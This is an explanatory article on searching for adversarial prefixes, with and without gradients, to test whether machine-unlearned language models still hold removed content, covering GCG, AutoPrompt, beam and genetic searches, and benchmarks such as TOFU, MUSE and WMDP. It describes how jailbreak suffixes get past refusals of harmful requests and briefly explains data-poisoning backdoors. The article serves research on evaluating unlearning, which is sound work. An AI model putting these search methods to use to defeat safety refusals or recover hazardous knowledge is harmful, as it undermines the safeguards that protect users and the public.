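# Searching for adversarial prompts without gradients, and using them to test whether a language model has unlearned

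## What are an adversarial prefix and an unlearned model?

An adversarial prefix is a string of tokens that makes a language model produce a chosen output when placed before a prompt. Researchers search for a prefix that works on a particular model. An unlearned model is a language model that its developers have altered after training so that it should no longer produce certain content, such as a private person's details or the text of a novel. If an unlearned model gives blank or wrong answers to ordinary questions, researchers can test the alteration by searching for a prefix that brings back the right answers. Finding one suggests that the alteration only hid the content. Most published tests of this kind use open research models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets).

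### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token.

The text that a search tries to make the model produce is the target output. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. For long answers that product becomes tiny, so researchers work with the loss instead: they take the negative natural logarithm of each token's probability and average over the answer. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, train their models on this quantity:

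loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(aᵢ | question, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

where a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer. Suppose that the question asks which genre a made-up novelist writes in, that the target output is "historical fiction", and that each of the two words is one token. With figures invented for illustration:

| Prompt | p("historical") | p("fiction") after "historical" | p(whole answer) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
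| Question alone | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| Prefix + question | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The loss in the first row is (3.91 + 0.69) / 2. The most probable first word in that row is some other genre, perhaps "romance", so greedy decoding prints that instead. In the second row, the same question gets the target output if no other word reaches 0.40. A search can therefore treat the loss as a score and keep any string that lowers it. The loss can also fall before the printed answer changes. For example, a string that raises the probability of "historical" from 0.02 to 0.10 is progress, even though it may leave the answer at "romance".

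### Two meanings of "trigger"

Some authors call a string of this kind a trigger, but the same literature also uses that word for something else. Here it means a string found by searching a model that nobody has tampered with. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), looks for an adversarial suffix, which is like a prefix but follows the prompt. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes GCG as adjusting the suffix to make the model open with an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, the answer is". GCG's inventors built it to get past refusals of harmful requests, and Chen and colleagues used it on unlearned models.

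In the second sense an attacker puts the trigger there. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey, describe how someone contaminates the training data so that a specific pattern later calls up a specific harmful response. This is a backdoor, and its pattern is a planted trigger. The attacker knows the pattern in advance, and the association exists only because training created it. An adversarial prefix has no such author: it exploits whatever ordinary training left in the weights. (Whether a prefix search can confirm the removal of a planted trigger is a problem of its own.)

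### Why developers remove content, and what removal would mean

The first motive for unlearning was privacy. Language models memorise parts of their training data and can reproduce them, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives social security numbers as an example. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand deletion of their data. The second motive is copyright, for which *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites the lawsuits against OpenAI and GitHub. The third is hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model trained to refuse dangerous questions can still answer them if someone gets round the refusal, whereas a model without the knowledge cannot.

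These purposes set different standards. According to Shankar and colleagues, a publisher's complaint is met once the model stops printing the book, but for hazardous knowledge, only real removal is a meaningful defence. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, doubt that unlearning can achieve such removal. They warn that a model might rebuild a deleted chemical synthesis route from the harmless chemistry it kept. They regard privacy as the most workable use because it concerns identifiable records.

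The developer divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. Exact unlearning discards the model and trains a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. This retrained model defines what real forgetting looks like, but retraining a large model for every removal request takes far too much compute. Approximate unlearning instead starts from the finished model (the base model) and trains it briefly to try to make it behave like the retrained model.

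The retrained model matters as a reference because a model can score above zero on questions about text it was never trained on. Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors and asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 about their lives. They scored the replies by ROUGE-L, which here measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the reply in the same order. The model scored 0.36 before training on the invented authors and 0.98 afterward. The first score is presumably above zero because the correct answers repeat the author's name and much of the question. An unlearned model that scores 0.36 has therefore not necessarily leaked anything. Unlearning can also go too far. Lee and colleagues observe that if it makes the loss on a deleted text abnormally high, that loss reveals that the text was once in the training data.

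### How the main unlearning methods work

Most unlearning methods minimise a weighted sum of two terms, one that damages performance on the forget set and one that protects performance on the retain set.

**Gradient difference** is the simplest method. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss to change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, raising the loss there. Gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on the retain set, so it minimises the retain loss minus the forget loss. Its weakness is that the forget loss can rise without limit. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient ascent alone keeps pushing the loss up with roughly constant strength even after the answer has become improbable, until the model produces gibberish on every subject, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

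**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** is their repair. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and treats each forget-set answer as a rejected one with no preferred partner. The forget loss becomes

(2/β) · ln(1 + (p_now / p_base)^β)

averaged over the forget set, where p_now and p_base are the probabilities that the current model and the base model give to the whole answer, and β is a setting. This cannot fall below zero, and the push weakens as the answer becomes rarer. At the start the push equals that of gradient ascent. With β at 0.1, the value that Lee and colleagues use, an answer that has fallen to a thousandth of its original probability still receives about two-thirds of it. The brake is gentle, then, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient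 ascent.

**SimNPO** drops NPO's comparison with the base model. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that NPO pushes the model further from the base model on every example, even those the base model barely remembered. Effort therefore goes into the easy examples, while well-memorised ones are not unlearned as well. SimNPO uses only the current probability of the answer, adjusted for its length. According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), nothing in SimNPO's forget loss keeps the model near its starting point, and the paper reports a stark loss of general ability even with a retain term.

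**"I don't know" training** replaces every answer in the forget set with one of a hundred phrasings of "I do not know the answer", then trains on these replies and on the retain set in the ordinary way. A variant, IdkDPO, uses preference training instead. The plain version's loss has no term for the true answer. It teaches the model how to reply to a certain kind of question, and of all these methods it seems the most likely to leave the facts in the model.

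**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** works on the model's activations rather than its answers. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes in its middle layers on the way from prompt to reply. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) notes that Li and colleagues introduced the method under the name CUT. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) describes a form in which training pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a scaled random vector, while a second term keeps the activations for harmless text close to the original ones. Later layers then receive noise when the topic is forbidden. The early version took its direction from the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" some subject and "You are an expert at" it. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, it cut accuracy on hazardous biology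 questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, the model also lost much of its knowledge of related subjects, namely introductory virology and computer security.

### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Three benchmarks recur in this literature, and they differ in how the content got into the model. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), by Maini and colleagues, covers 200 invented authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, written by GPT-4. Experimenters first train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). Because the authors appear nowhere else, experimenters know that the model learned about them from this training. They can also create the reference model by repeating the training without the forgotten authors. To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues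 calculate how probable several false answers to each forgotten question are relative to a reworded true one, then apply a statistical test to the two sets of ratios. With only two authors to forget, the test could distinguish the reference model from every model that their four baseline methods produced. With more authors to forget, some models scored well on forgetting, but unlearning had left them unusable. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed of the field.

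MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) tests unlearning on real text, using BBC articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. It checks whether a model can still continue passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an outsider could detect that they were in the training data. The other three criteria concern the developer, and cover whether the model keeps its general ability and whether the method can handle large deletions and repeated requests. Most of the eight methods tested on 7-billion-parameter models reduced memorisation to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage.

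WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, but the public release has 3,668, with about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The usual procedure takes the letter with the highest probability under the model as its answer. Because the model learned this knowledge in its original training, retraining one without it for comparison would be expensive, so the 25% score serves as a rough substitute. Fan and colleagues' 2027 benchmark study finds that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning, because choosing among options shows little about what the model writes when it answers freely.

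### What the tester can see

How a tester searches depends on how much of the model they can access. If they can see only text, they send a prompt, read the reply and judge how much of the answer it contains. If they can also see output probabilities, they can compute the loss on the target output and detect that a string helps before the reply changes. If they have the full weights, they can also inspect the activations and compute gradients, which indicate what changes to the prompt might lower the loss.

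Black-box access covers the first two levels, where the tester sees the model's outputs but not its weights, activations or gradients. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses both levels within one search method. For open questions about TOFU authors, a second language model grades the replies, and for WMDP, the score is the probability of the correct letter. The search is gradient-free, meaning that it only runs the target model forward. A tester who has the weights can also use this kind of search.

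Papers use "gray-box" and "black-box" differently. Shankar and colleagues reserve "gray-box" for an adversary who knows the model's architecture or knows that unlearning took place. They classify GCG as a black-box attack even though its search needs gradients, perhaps because anyone can paste the finished string into a text box without special access to the model.

At every level, the tester is trying to find out why the model gives a wrong or empty reply to the ordinary question. The answer may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there but this wording fails to produce it. Maini and colleagues describe an "illusion of forgetting", in which greedy decoding starts to produce wrong answers while the true answer stays as probable as before. Li and colleagues raise the case of a model that retains hazardous knowledge but refuses to give it. Repeating the ordinary question won't show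 whether the knowledge is gone. Rybak and colleagues reason that if it is truly gone, no prompt should reliably bring it out, so testers search for a prompt that does.

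## What is the search looking for, and what do gradients add?

On a single question, such a search can use the loss on the correct answer as its score. On a set of N questions, the tester looks for the prefix x that makes the average loss as low as possible:

L(x) = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(answerⱼ | x + questionⱼ)

The sum runs over the questions, and "x + questionⱼ" is the prefix followed by question j. Only x changes during the search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG with a loss of this form, which also uses the probability of the whole target output. Dividing each term by the number of tokens in the answer makes no difference when there is only one question, but with several questions it stops long answers from dominating the sum.

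A lower average loss does not always mean more right answers. Suppose two questions have one-token answers, and the model gives the right answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.000001. String A raises the 0.3 to 0.6, which guarantees that greedy decoding prints that answer. String B leaves the 0.3 alone and raises the other probability to 0.0001, so it may recover neither answer. A lowers the average loss by 0.35 and B lowers it by 2.30, so the search selects B. This is a reason to report the attack success rate next to the loss, as Zou and colleagues do.

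### One question or many

With N = 1, the search produces a prefix for one question and can use any tokens that make that question's answer more probable, including tokens that hint at it. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024; a different Zou) used GCG to find 20-token strings that make a chat model print a chosen sentence even with no question attached. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 printed 40% of their Wikipedia sentences word for word, and Vicuna, a chat model of the same size, printed 66%. The strings look like gibberish, but some contain pieces of the target. For example, the string for a sentence about a street in Minneapolis includes the token "Minnesota".

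A universal prefix has to work on many questions, so it has less room for hints about each, but a search can still fit it too closely to the questions it was given. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version of GCG adapted to unlearned models and optimises its prefix on six WMDP questions. A perfect score on those six would prove little. With four options per question, a string that merely scrambled the model's choices would get all six right about once in 4,096 tries, and a search can score that many strings within minutes or hours.

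The score on held-out questions matters most because the search never used them. A prefix cannot have picked up their answers from the search, unless they overlap with the answers that the search did use. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 others. On Llama 2 it succeeded on 88% of the first group and 84% of the second, so it had hardly overfitted. The model normally refuses these requests, but it had not been made to unlearn anything. If a prefix for an unlearned model scored much higher on the questions used to find it than on held-out ones, that would suggest it mostly helps with the answers used in the search.

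### Which text to aim for

When Zou and colleagues used GCG on requests, their target was an affirmative opening that repeats the request, rather than a full answer. They argue that targeting a full answer would require one wording when many would do, and would tie the adversarial string to one request. They expected a model that had begun to comply to continue. They also advise against a one-token target such as "Sure", because a string could make that token probable by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

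The weakness of this loss is that it does not depend on what follows the opening. For the question about the novelist's genre, suppose a string gives every token of the target "Sure, the answer is" a probability of 0.99. The average loss per token is 0.01, which is almost perfect, but the next word may still be "romance". *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) reports this failure in chat models. Even when the loss was near zero, the continuation was often incomplete or unfaithful to the request, and supplying the opening directly did not fix this.

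This matters more when testing unlearning than when testing refusals. A model that refuses may be able to supply the content once it starts to comply, but an unlearned model may have no correct content to give after the opening. If the reply then goes wrong, the tester can't tell whether the knowledge is missing or the search targeted the wrong words.

Aiming for the answer itself avoids that problem, but the tester must know the answer beforehand, and long answers are hard to force. In Cherepanova and Zou's experiments, GCG succeeded on 91% of targets of up to 10 tokens with Vicuna and 71% with Llama 2, both at 7 billion parameters. For targets longer than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% and 10%, respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the string mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply, after which the model continues from its own text. Lengthening the string from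 20 to 30 tokens raised Llama 2's success rate on the Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%. The easiest targets that still test for knowledge are short answers, such as "historical fiction" or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

### Why text cannot move in small steps

If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the prefix is 20 tokens long, there are 32,000²⁰ possible prefixes, or about 10⁹⁰. A machine that scored a million of them every second would need about 4 × 10⁷⁶ years to try them all. The tester needs only a prefix that works, not the best one, but random sampling is a poor way to find one in a space this large.

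Attacks on image classifiers search an equally large space using gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which way to change each pixel's brightness. Because brightness can change by tiny amounts, the attacker can shift every pixel slightly that way, recompute the gradient and repeat. Each step is small enough for the gradient to stay roughly accurate.

Tokens can't be changed gradually. Nothing lies between "cat" and "dog" in a vocabulary, and the smallest change to a prefix of fixed length replaces a whole token. Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that could in principle be adjusted gradually. But the adjusted list will usually match no token, so nobody could type it as text. Zou and colleagues tried two earlier methods, PEZ and GBDA, that optimise continuous quantities and turn them into tokens. Neither made Vicuna or Llama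 2 output any of 100 target strings exactly.

### From HotFlip to GCG

The methods that led to GCG use the gradient differently: they predict what a whole replacement would do. Write the token at one position as a list with an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with 1 for the token that is there and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the model's table of embeddings picks out the right embedding. Because this is a multiplication, the loss has a gradient with respect to the list, with one entry g for each token in the vocabulary. The predicted effect of replacing token a with token b is

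change in loss ≈ g_b − g_a

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied this formula to classifiers that read text character by character. One forward pass and one backward pass (the computation that yields the gradient) predict the effect of every possible replacement, whereas exact figures would take a forward pass for each. In one example, changing one letter of "mood" moved a news story about Soweto from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. HotFlip looks for replacements that raise the loss on the correct label. A search that tries to force a target output uses the same formula to lower the loss on that target.

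Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, extended the idea to strings that work on any input. They called these strings "triggers", though they are found by search rather than planted. To find them, they placed the same string in front of every text in a batch and averaged the gradient over the batch. On a classifier of film reviews, adding one word cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%, three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten words cut it to 13%, so longer strings were stronger here too.

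*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) brought the method close to its use on unlearned models by using it to test which facts a language model had learned. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues argue that a prompt gives only a lower bound on this, because a model may know a fact and still fail when the prompt is badly worded. They therefore searched for extra tokens that would get BERT and RoBERTa, two early models that fill in blanks, to produce the facts. With these tokens, a model's first guess was right for 43.3% of the facts in a standard test, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt.

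AutoPrompt uses one batch of examples to compute the gradient that shortlists replacement tokens, and a separate batch to score them. It then uses development data to choose the best prompt of the whole run, and reports that prompt's score on test data not used in any earlier stage.

GCG followed in 2023 and differs from AutoPrompt mainly in which positions it searches. AutoPrompt chooses one position in the string at each step and tries replacements only there, whereas GCG tries replacements at all positions. Zou and colleagues compared the two with the same number of forward passes per step. With GCG, Vicuna produced 88% of the target strings exactly and Llama 2 produced 57%, compared with 25% and 3% with AutoPrompt. Both methods rank tokens with the same kind of gradient, so the gain came from searching all positions at each step.

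### One step of GCG

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran GCG with a string of 10 tokens, 256 candidates per position and a batch of 128. With those settings and a vocabulary of 32,000, a step goes as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current string and the question. The gradient predicts the effect of putting each of the 32,000 tokens at each of the 10 positions, which makes 320,000 single swaps.
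2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most favourable predictions. This leaves 2,560 swaps.
3. Draw 128 swaps at random from the shortlist, and apply each to its own copy of the current string.
4. Run the model forward on all 128 copies and compute the actual loss of each.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss as the new string, and begin again.

The gradient cuts the number of possible swaps by a factor of 125, and the random draw cuts it by another factor of 20, so the model runs on one in every 2,500. These forward passes take most of the computing time. Zou and colleagues used larger settings, with 20 tokens, 256 candidates and a batch of 512, which meant scoring 256,000 strings over 500 steps.

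In the published algorithm, the best copy replaces the current string even if the copy has a higher loss. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next, so a tester should save the best string found so far.

To find a universal string, the search adds up the gradients in step 1 and the losses in step 4 over all the requests. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another only when the string worked on all the earlier ones. They also limited the size of each request's gradient before adding it, so that no single request could dominate the shortlist.

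### Why the forward passes have the last word

Steps 4 and 5 are necessary because the predictions can be badly wrong. A gradient describes the slope of the loss at the current token, and a swap jumps a long way from there. For a toy example, shrink the embedding to a single number e, and let the loss be (e − 1)² + 0.5. The current token, "the", has e = 0. The loss there is 1.50 and the slope is −2, so the predicted loss for any other token is 1.50 − 2e:

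| Token | e | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" (current) | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| "harbour" | 3.0 | −4.50 | 4.50 |
| "novel" | 1.2 | −0.90 | 0.54 |
| "under" | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| "seven" | −0.5 | 2.50 | 2.75 |

The token "harbour" would triple the loss, because the curve turns upwards at e = 1. The gradient still ranks it first, with a predicted loss below zero, which is impossible for this kind of loss. If the shortlist holds three tokens and the search runs the model on all of them, it rejects "harbour" and takes "novel". The search does not run the model on "seven", which is not on the shortlist. That does no harm here, but in a real model the shortlist can leave out tokens that would have helped.

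In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) measured how often the ranking misleads. They wanted prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to see what the feature responds to rather than to attack the model. For 50 such features, they took prompts from earlier GCG runs and tried replacing tokens with ones from either a gradient shortlist of 1,024 or the model's own next-token predictions, which need no gradient.

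Within the gradient shortlist, swaps that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly over the ranks, though the top ranks held more than their share of the largest improvements. Swaps taken from the model's predictions also improved the prompt, many of them with tokens that the gradient had ranked near the bottom, mostly punctuation and formatting. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with favourable gradients improved the prompt more often. The ranking is therefore informative but noisy. Activating one feature is a different objective from raising the probability of an answer, so the exact pattern may not carry over to prefix searches.

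Unlearning can make the ranking worse. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), the gradients GCG uses are unreliable and uninformative in models unlearned with RMU, which pushes activations towards a random vector. On such a model, the shortlist may be little better than a random sample, even if some string would recover the answer.

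It is harder to say how much a search would lose without the gradient. Howe and colleagues include a gradient-free baseline, RandomToken, which they treat as a weaker attack than GCG. But RandomToken draws all 10 tokens afresh on every try, while GCG changes one token at a time and builds on its best result, so the comparison does not isolate the gradient's contribution.

GCG uses the gradient only to propose the shortlist in steps 1 and 2. The remaining steps need forward passes and the probability of the target output, which a tester with black-box access may have. Another source of proposals, such as the model's own next-token predictions, can replace the gradient. If its proposals are worse than the gradient's, the search will need more forward passes to find a good one.

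## How can a prefix be found without gradients?

Without a gradient to shortlist replacements, a search can draw tokens at random, alter strings that have already scored well, or append tokens that a language model predicts.

### Gradient-free does not mean black-box

A gradient-free search may still need more than black-box access. One method described below computes no gradients during the attack but must read the model's activations, so only someone with the weights can use it.

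Most searches over tokens score a string by the probability of the target output, so they cannot run on a black-box service that returns only text. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, adapted several searches to audit models for unwanted behaviour. Their methods do not use the audited model's weights, activations or gradients, but they acknowledge that their main method needs next-token probabilities and so cannot run on a text-only service.

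A tester who sees only the model's text can still give a universal prefix a graded score by counting how many of the N questions the model answers correctly. With a single question, the answer is either right or wrong, so the search has no measure of progress until it succeeds.

The compute used by a search is naturally measured in forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the model on one string, question and target output, so scoring a string on N questions takes N forward passes. Prefixes take more compute than suffixes because a language model processes text from left to right. Software can store the computation for the question and reuse it for every candidate suffix, but changing a prefix changes the computation for everything after it. For this reason, Howe and colleagues ran their prefix experiment with only one random seed.

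### Random strings

The simplest method fills every position with a token drawn at random from the vocabulary and uses the result. It needs no forward passes to find the string. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, used it as a control. They gave each harmful request in two standard collections, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, one random suffix, and compared the attack success rate with that of 25 steps of GCG:

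| Model and requests | One random suffix | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% |

The random suffixes may have contributed nothing. In the same study's other experiments, Llama 2 complied with 40 of the 320 HarmBench requests (12.5%) without any attack, and Qwen2.5 complied with 26 (8.1%), both higher than the success rates with a random suffix. A test of an unlearned model needs the same two baselines, with no prefix and with a random prefix.

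RandomToken, the baseline of Howe and colleagues, turns this into a search by repeating it:

1. Draw all 10 tokens at random.
2. Run the model once on the resulting prompt.
3. Stop if the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, discard the string and return to step 1.

Each round takes one forward pass, and the tester only has to see whether the attack worked. Howe and colleagues allowed 1,280 rounds, which equals the number of strings GCG scores in 10 steps of 128 strings each. But they gave GCG only two steps, or 256 strings, on three of their six classification tasks.

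He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, used a version that remembers the string with the best loss and falls back on it if no string succeeds. It never builds on that string, because the next 10 tokens are all new again. They allowed it 500 forward passes, against 1,280 for GCG plus 10 gradient computations, and attacked classifiers with two possible labels:

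| Classifier | Task | RandomToken | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Film reviews | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Film reviews | 98% | 99% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Film reviews | 73% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Spam | 55% | 96% |

These rates are high for random strings, but a classifier with two labels has only one wrong answer to give. Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness, since ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right letter 94% of the time. An open question about a novelist's genre has no short list of answers to guess from, so these results are weak evidence of how often random strings would recover a fact.

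### Why it helps to keep what works

Suppose a four-token prefix works only if every position holds a helpful token, and one token in a hundred is helpful at each position. A random prefix then works with probability (1/100)⁴, so RandomToken needs 100 million tries on average.

Now suppose that each helpful token improves the score by itself, and that the search keeps every improvement. It changes one random position at a time. When m positions still need a helpful token, a change succeeds with probability (m/4) × (1/100). The expected number of tries is

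400 × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 833

For a 20-token prefix, the same calculation gives about 7,200 tries, compared with 10⁴⁰ for random strings. Random search with memory works like this:

1. Score the current prefix.
2. Choose one position at random and put a random token there.
3. Score the changed prefix.
4. Keep the change if the score has improved, and otherwise restore the old token. Return to step 2.

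Each round takes one forward pass per question. The tester needs a graded score, usually the probability of the target output. The tester can use a GPU efficiently by scoring many random changes at once and keeping the best, which is GCG without the gradient shortlist.

Take the question about the invented novelist from earlier, with "historical fiction" as the target output. The probabilities below are invented for illustration:

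| Round | Change | Prefix scored | p(target output) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | river seven the under | 0.012 | |
| 1 | "the" to "novel" | river seven novel under | 0.030 | Keep |
| 2 | "river" to "blue" | blue seven novel under | 0.021 | Restore "river" |
| 3 | "under" to "genre" | river seven novel genre | 0.110 | Keep |

After four forward passes, the average loss has fallen from 2.21 to 1.10. RandomToken would have discarded "novel" after round 1, and would have needed to draw "novel" and "genre" again in the same round.

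The calculation assumes that helpful tokens help one at a time. If two tokens raise the probability only when they appear together, step 4 rejects each change on its own, and the search can get stuck on a prefix that no single swap improves. RandomToken can't get stuck this way because it never stays on one prefix. The usual remedy is to restart the search from several random prefixes. When Cardoso and colleagues searched for prompts that activate a chosen feature inside a model, prompts optimised in parallel often ended with drastically different losses. Skapars and Manino found that a few short runs from different starts beat one long run with the same total computing time.

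### Genetic search

A genetic search maintains a population of prefixes and can combine parts of them. One generation goes as follows:

1. Score every prefix in the population.
2. Choose pairs of parents, favouring those with better scores.
3. Cross each pair: cut both parents at the same position and join the beginning of one to the end of the other.
4. Mutate the children by replacing an occasional token with a random one.
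5. Score the children and keep the best prefixes for the next generation.

With 50 children per generation, this costs 50 forward passes per question. The tester needs the same graded score as for one-position search.

Crossover, which random search lacks, joins part of one parent prefix to part of another. If one parent is "river seven novel genre" and the other is "old castle the under", cutting both in the middle can produce "old castle novel genre". This helps when each half contributes independently of the other. In a language model, the effect of a token often depends on its neighbours, so a cut can destroy the combination that made a parent good.

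The starting population also matters. *AutoDAN*, a well-known genetic attack on refusals, starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts and uses a language model to rewrite them during the search. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) note this dependence on good starting prompts in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, and report that 50 attacks, each limited to two minutes, cost $10.25 in GPT-4 fees. No such set of successful prompts exists for an obscure fact that a model has supposedly unlearned, so random strings may be the only unbiased starting population.

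Cardoso and colleagues tested an evolutionary search that also uses gradients, called evolutionary prompt optimisation. Half of the mutations swapped in tokens from a shortlist chosen using gradients. The other half inserted tokens, deleted them or swapped in tokens that the model predicted. A tester without access to the model's weights would have to drop the gradient-based swaps.

### Beam search

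Random proposals waste most forward passes on tokens that do nothing. Sadasivan and colleagues take their proposals from the target model's own predictions instead. Their method, BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack), builds a suffix one token at a time:

1. Sample k₁ tokens from the model's predictions of what follows the prompt. Each token begins its own string.
2. For each string, sample k₂ possible next tokens from the predictions, and append each to its own copy. This makes k₁ × k₂ strings.
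3. Score every string by how probable it makes the target output.
4. Keep the k₁ best strings and return to step 2, until they reach the chosen length.

The method returns the best string it has scored, whatever its length. Each round requires k₁ × k₂ forward passes per question. Cardoso and colleagues point out that the forward pass that scores a string also yields the model's predictions for its next token, so proposing tokens takes almost no extra computation.

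Here is the earlier example again, from the same four-token start and with k₁ = k₂ = 2. The probabilities are again invented, and each string is the start plus the tokens shown:

| Round | Tokens after "river seven the under", with p(target output) | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ground 0.015; world 0.011 | Both |
| 2 | ground novel 0.040; ground railway 0.013; world of 0.010; world stories 0.034 | ground novel; world stories |
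| 3 | ground novel set 0.052; ground novel tells 0.038; world stories from 0.061; world stories about 0.090 | world stories about; world stories from |

The winning string was built from "world", which had the lower score in round 1. A search that kept only one string would have dropped it. Keeping several strings lets the beam search retain tokens that become useful later, but its three rounds took 10 forward passes, compared with three for the random search.

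Beam search also cannot correct its early choices. In the example, "the" is still in third place at the end, whereas the random search replaced it immediately. Cardoso and colleagues describe a feature that responds only to the token "foo". A search that can only append would produce "foo foo foo", even though a different context before a single "foo" might work better. They therefore allowed the search to insert tokens in the middle of the string.

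BEAST needs the model's predictions for the next token of the user's message, which a chat service doesn't provide because it closes the message before the model begins to predict. Another model can propose the tokens instead, leaving the target model only to score them. Howe and colleagues' targets were classifiers, which don't predict text, so they took proposals from a model with only 14 million parameters. BEAST's suffix continues the question, so the proposals can draw on its subject, but if a tester builds a prefix this way, the model proposes every token before it has seen the question.

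### The mutation buffer

A mutation buffer combines the small store of good strings with edits anywhere in the text. Skapars and Manino adapted theirs from FLRT, a method that Thompson and Sklar published in 2024. One round has four steps:

1. Take the best string in the buffer, which holds the eight best found so far.
2. Make eight altered copies. The edit is an append with probability 1/2, and an insertion, a deletion or a swap with probability 1/6 each. Skapars and Manino apply the chosen operation three times to each copy.
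3. Score the copies.
4. Keep the eight best strings and begin again.

The string can grow, shrink and change in the middle, so the tester doesn't have to guess the right length in advance. A round takes eight forward passes per question, not counting the compute used to generate proposals.

In this version, the score depends on more than the probability of one answer. Skapars and Manino also run the target model with a system prompt that openly asks for the behaviour. They reward strings that bring the model's ordinary next-token distribution, across the whole vocabulary, close to the one it has under that system prompt. This method is hard to apply to unlearning. If an open request for the novelist's genre fails to produce the answer, the comparison distribution will not favour it either, and the tester has to go back to using the probability of the known answer.

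### Estimated and predicted gradients

Forward passes can also estimate a gradient. The finite-difference method nudges the input a small distance h in some direction u, then the same distance the other way, and compares the losses:

slope along u ≈ [L(e + hu) − L(e − hu)] / 2h

Here e stands for the string's embeddings. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, a 10-token string has 40,960 numbers, and measuring each slope separately would take 81,920 forward passes. Methods such as NES and SPSA use fewer passes by nudging all the numbers at once in random directions. These methods still typically need hundreds to thousands of forward passes per example, according to Ciosek and colleagues.

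Estimating the gradient this way is usually a poor choice for language models. The tester must be able to feed embeddings directly into the model, which a text interface does not allow. Even an exact gradient ranks token swaps unreliably, and this method only approximates it. The few thousand forward passes used for the estimate could instead score a few thousand real swaps.

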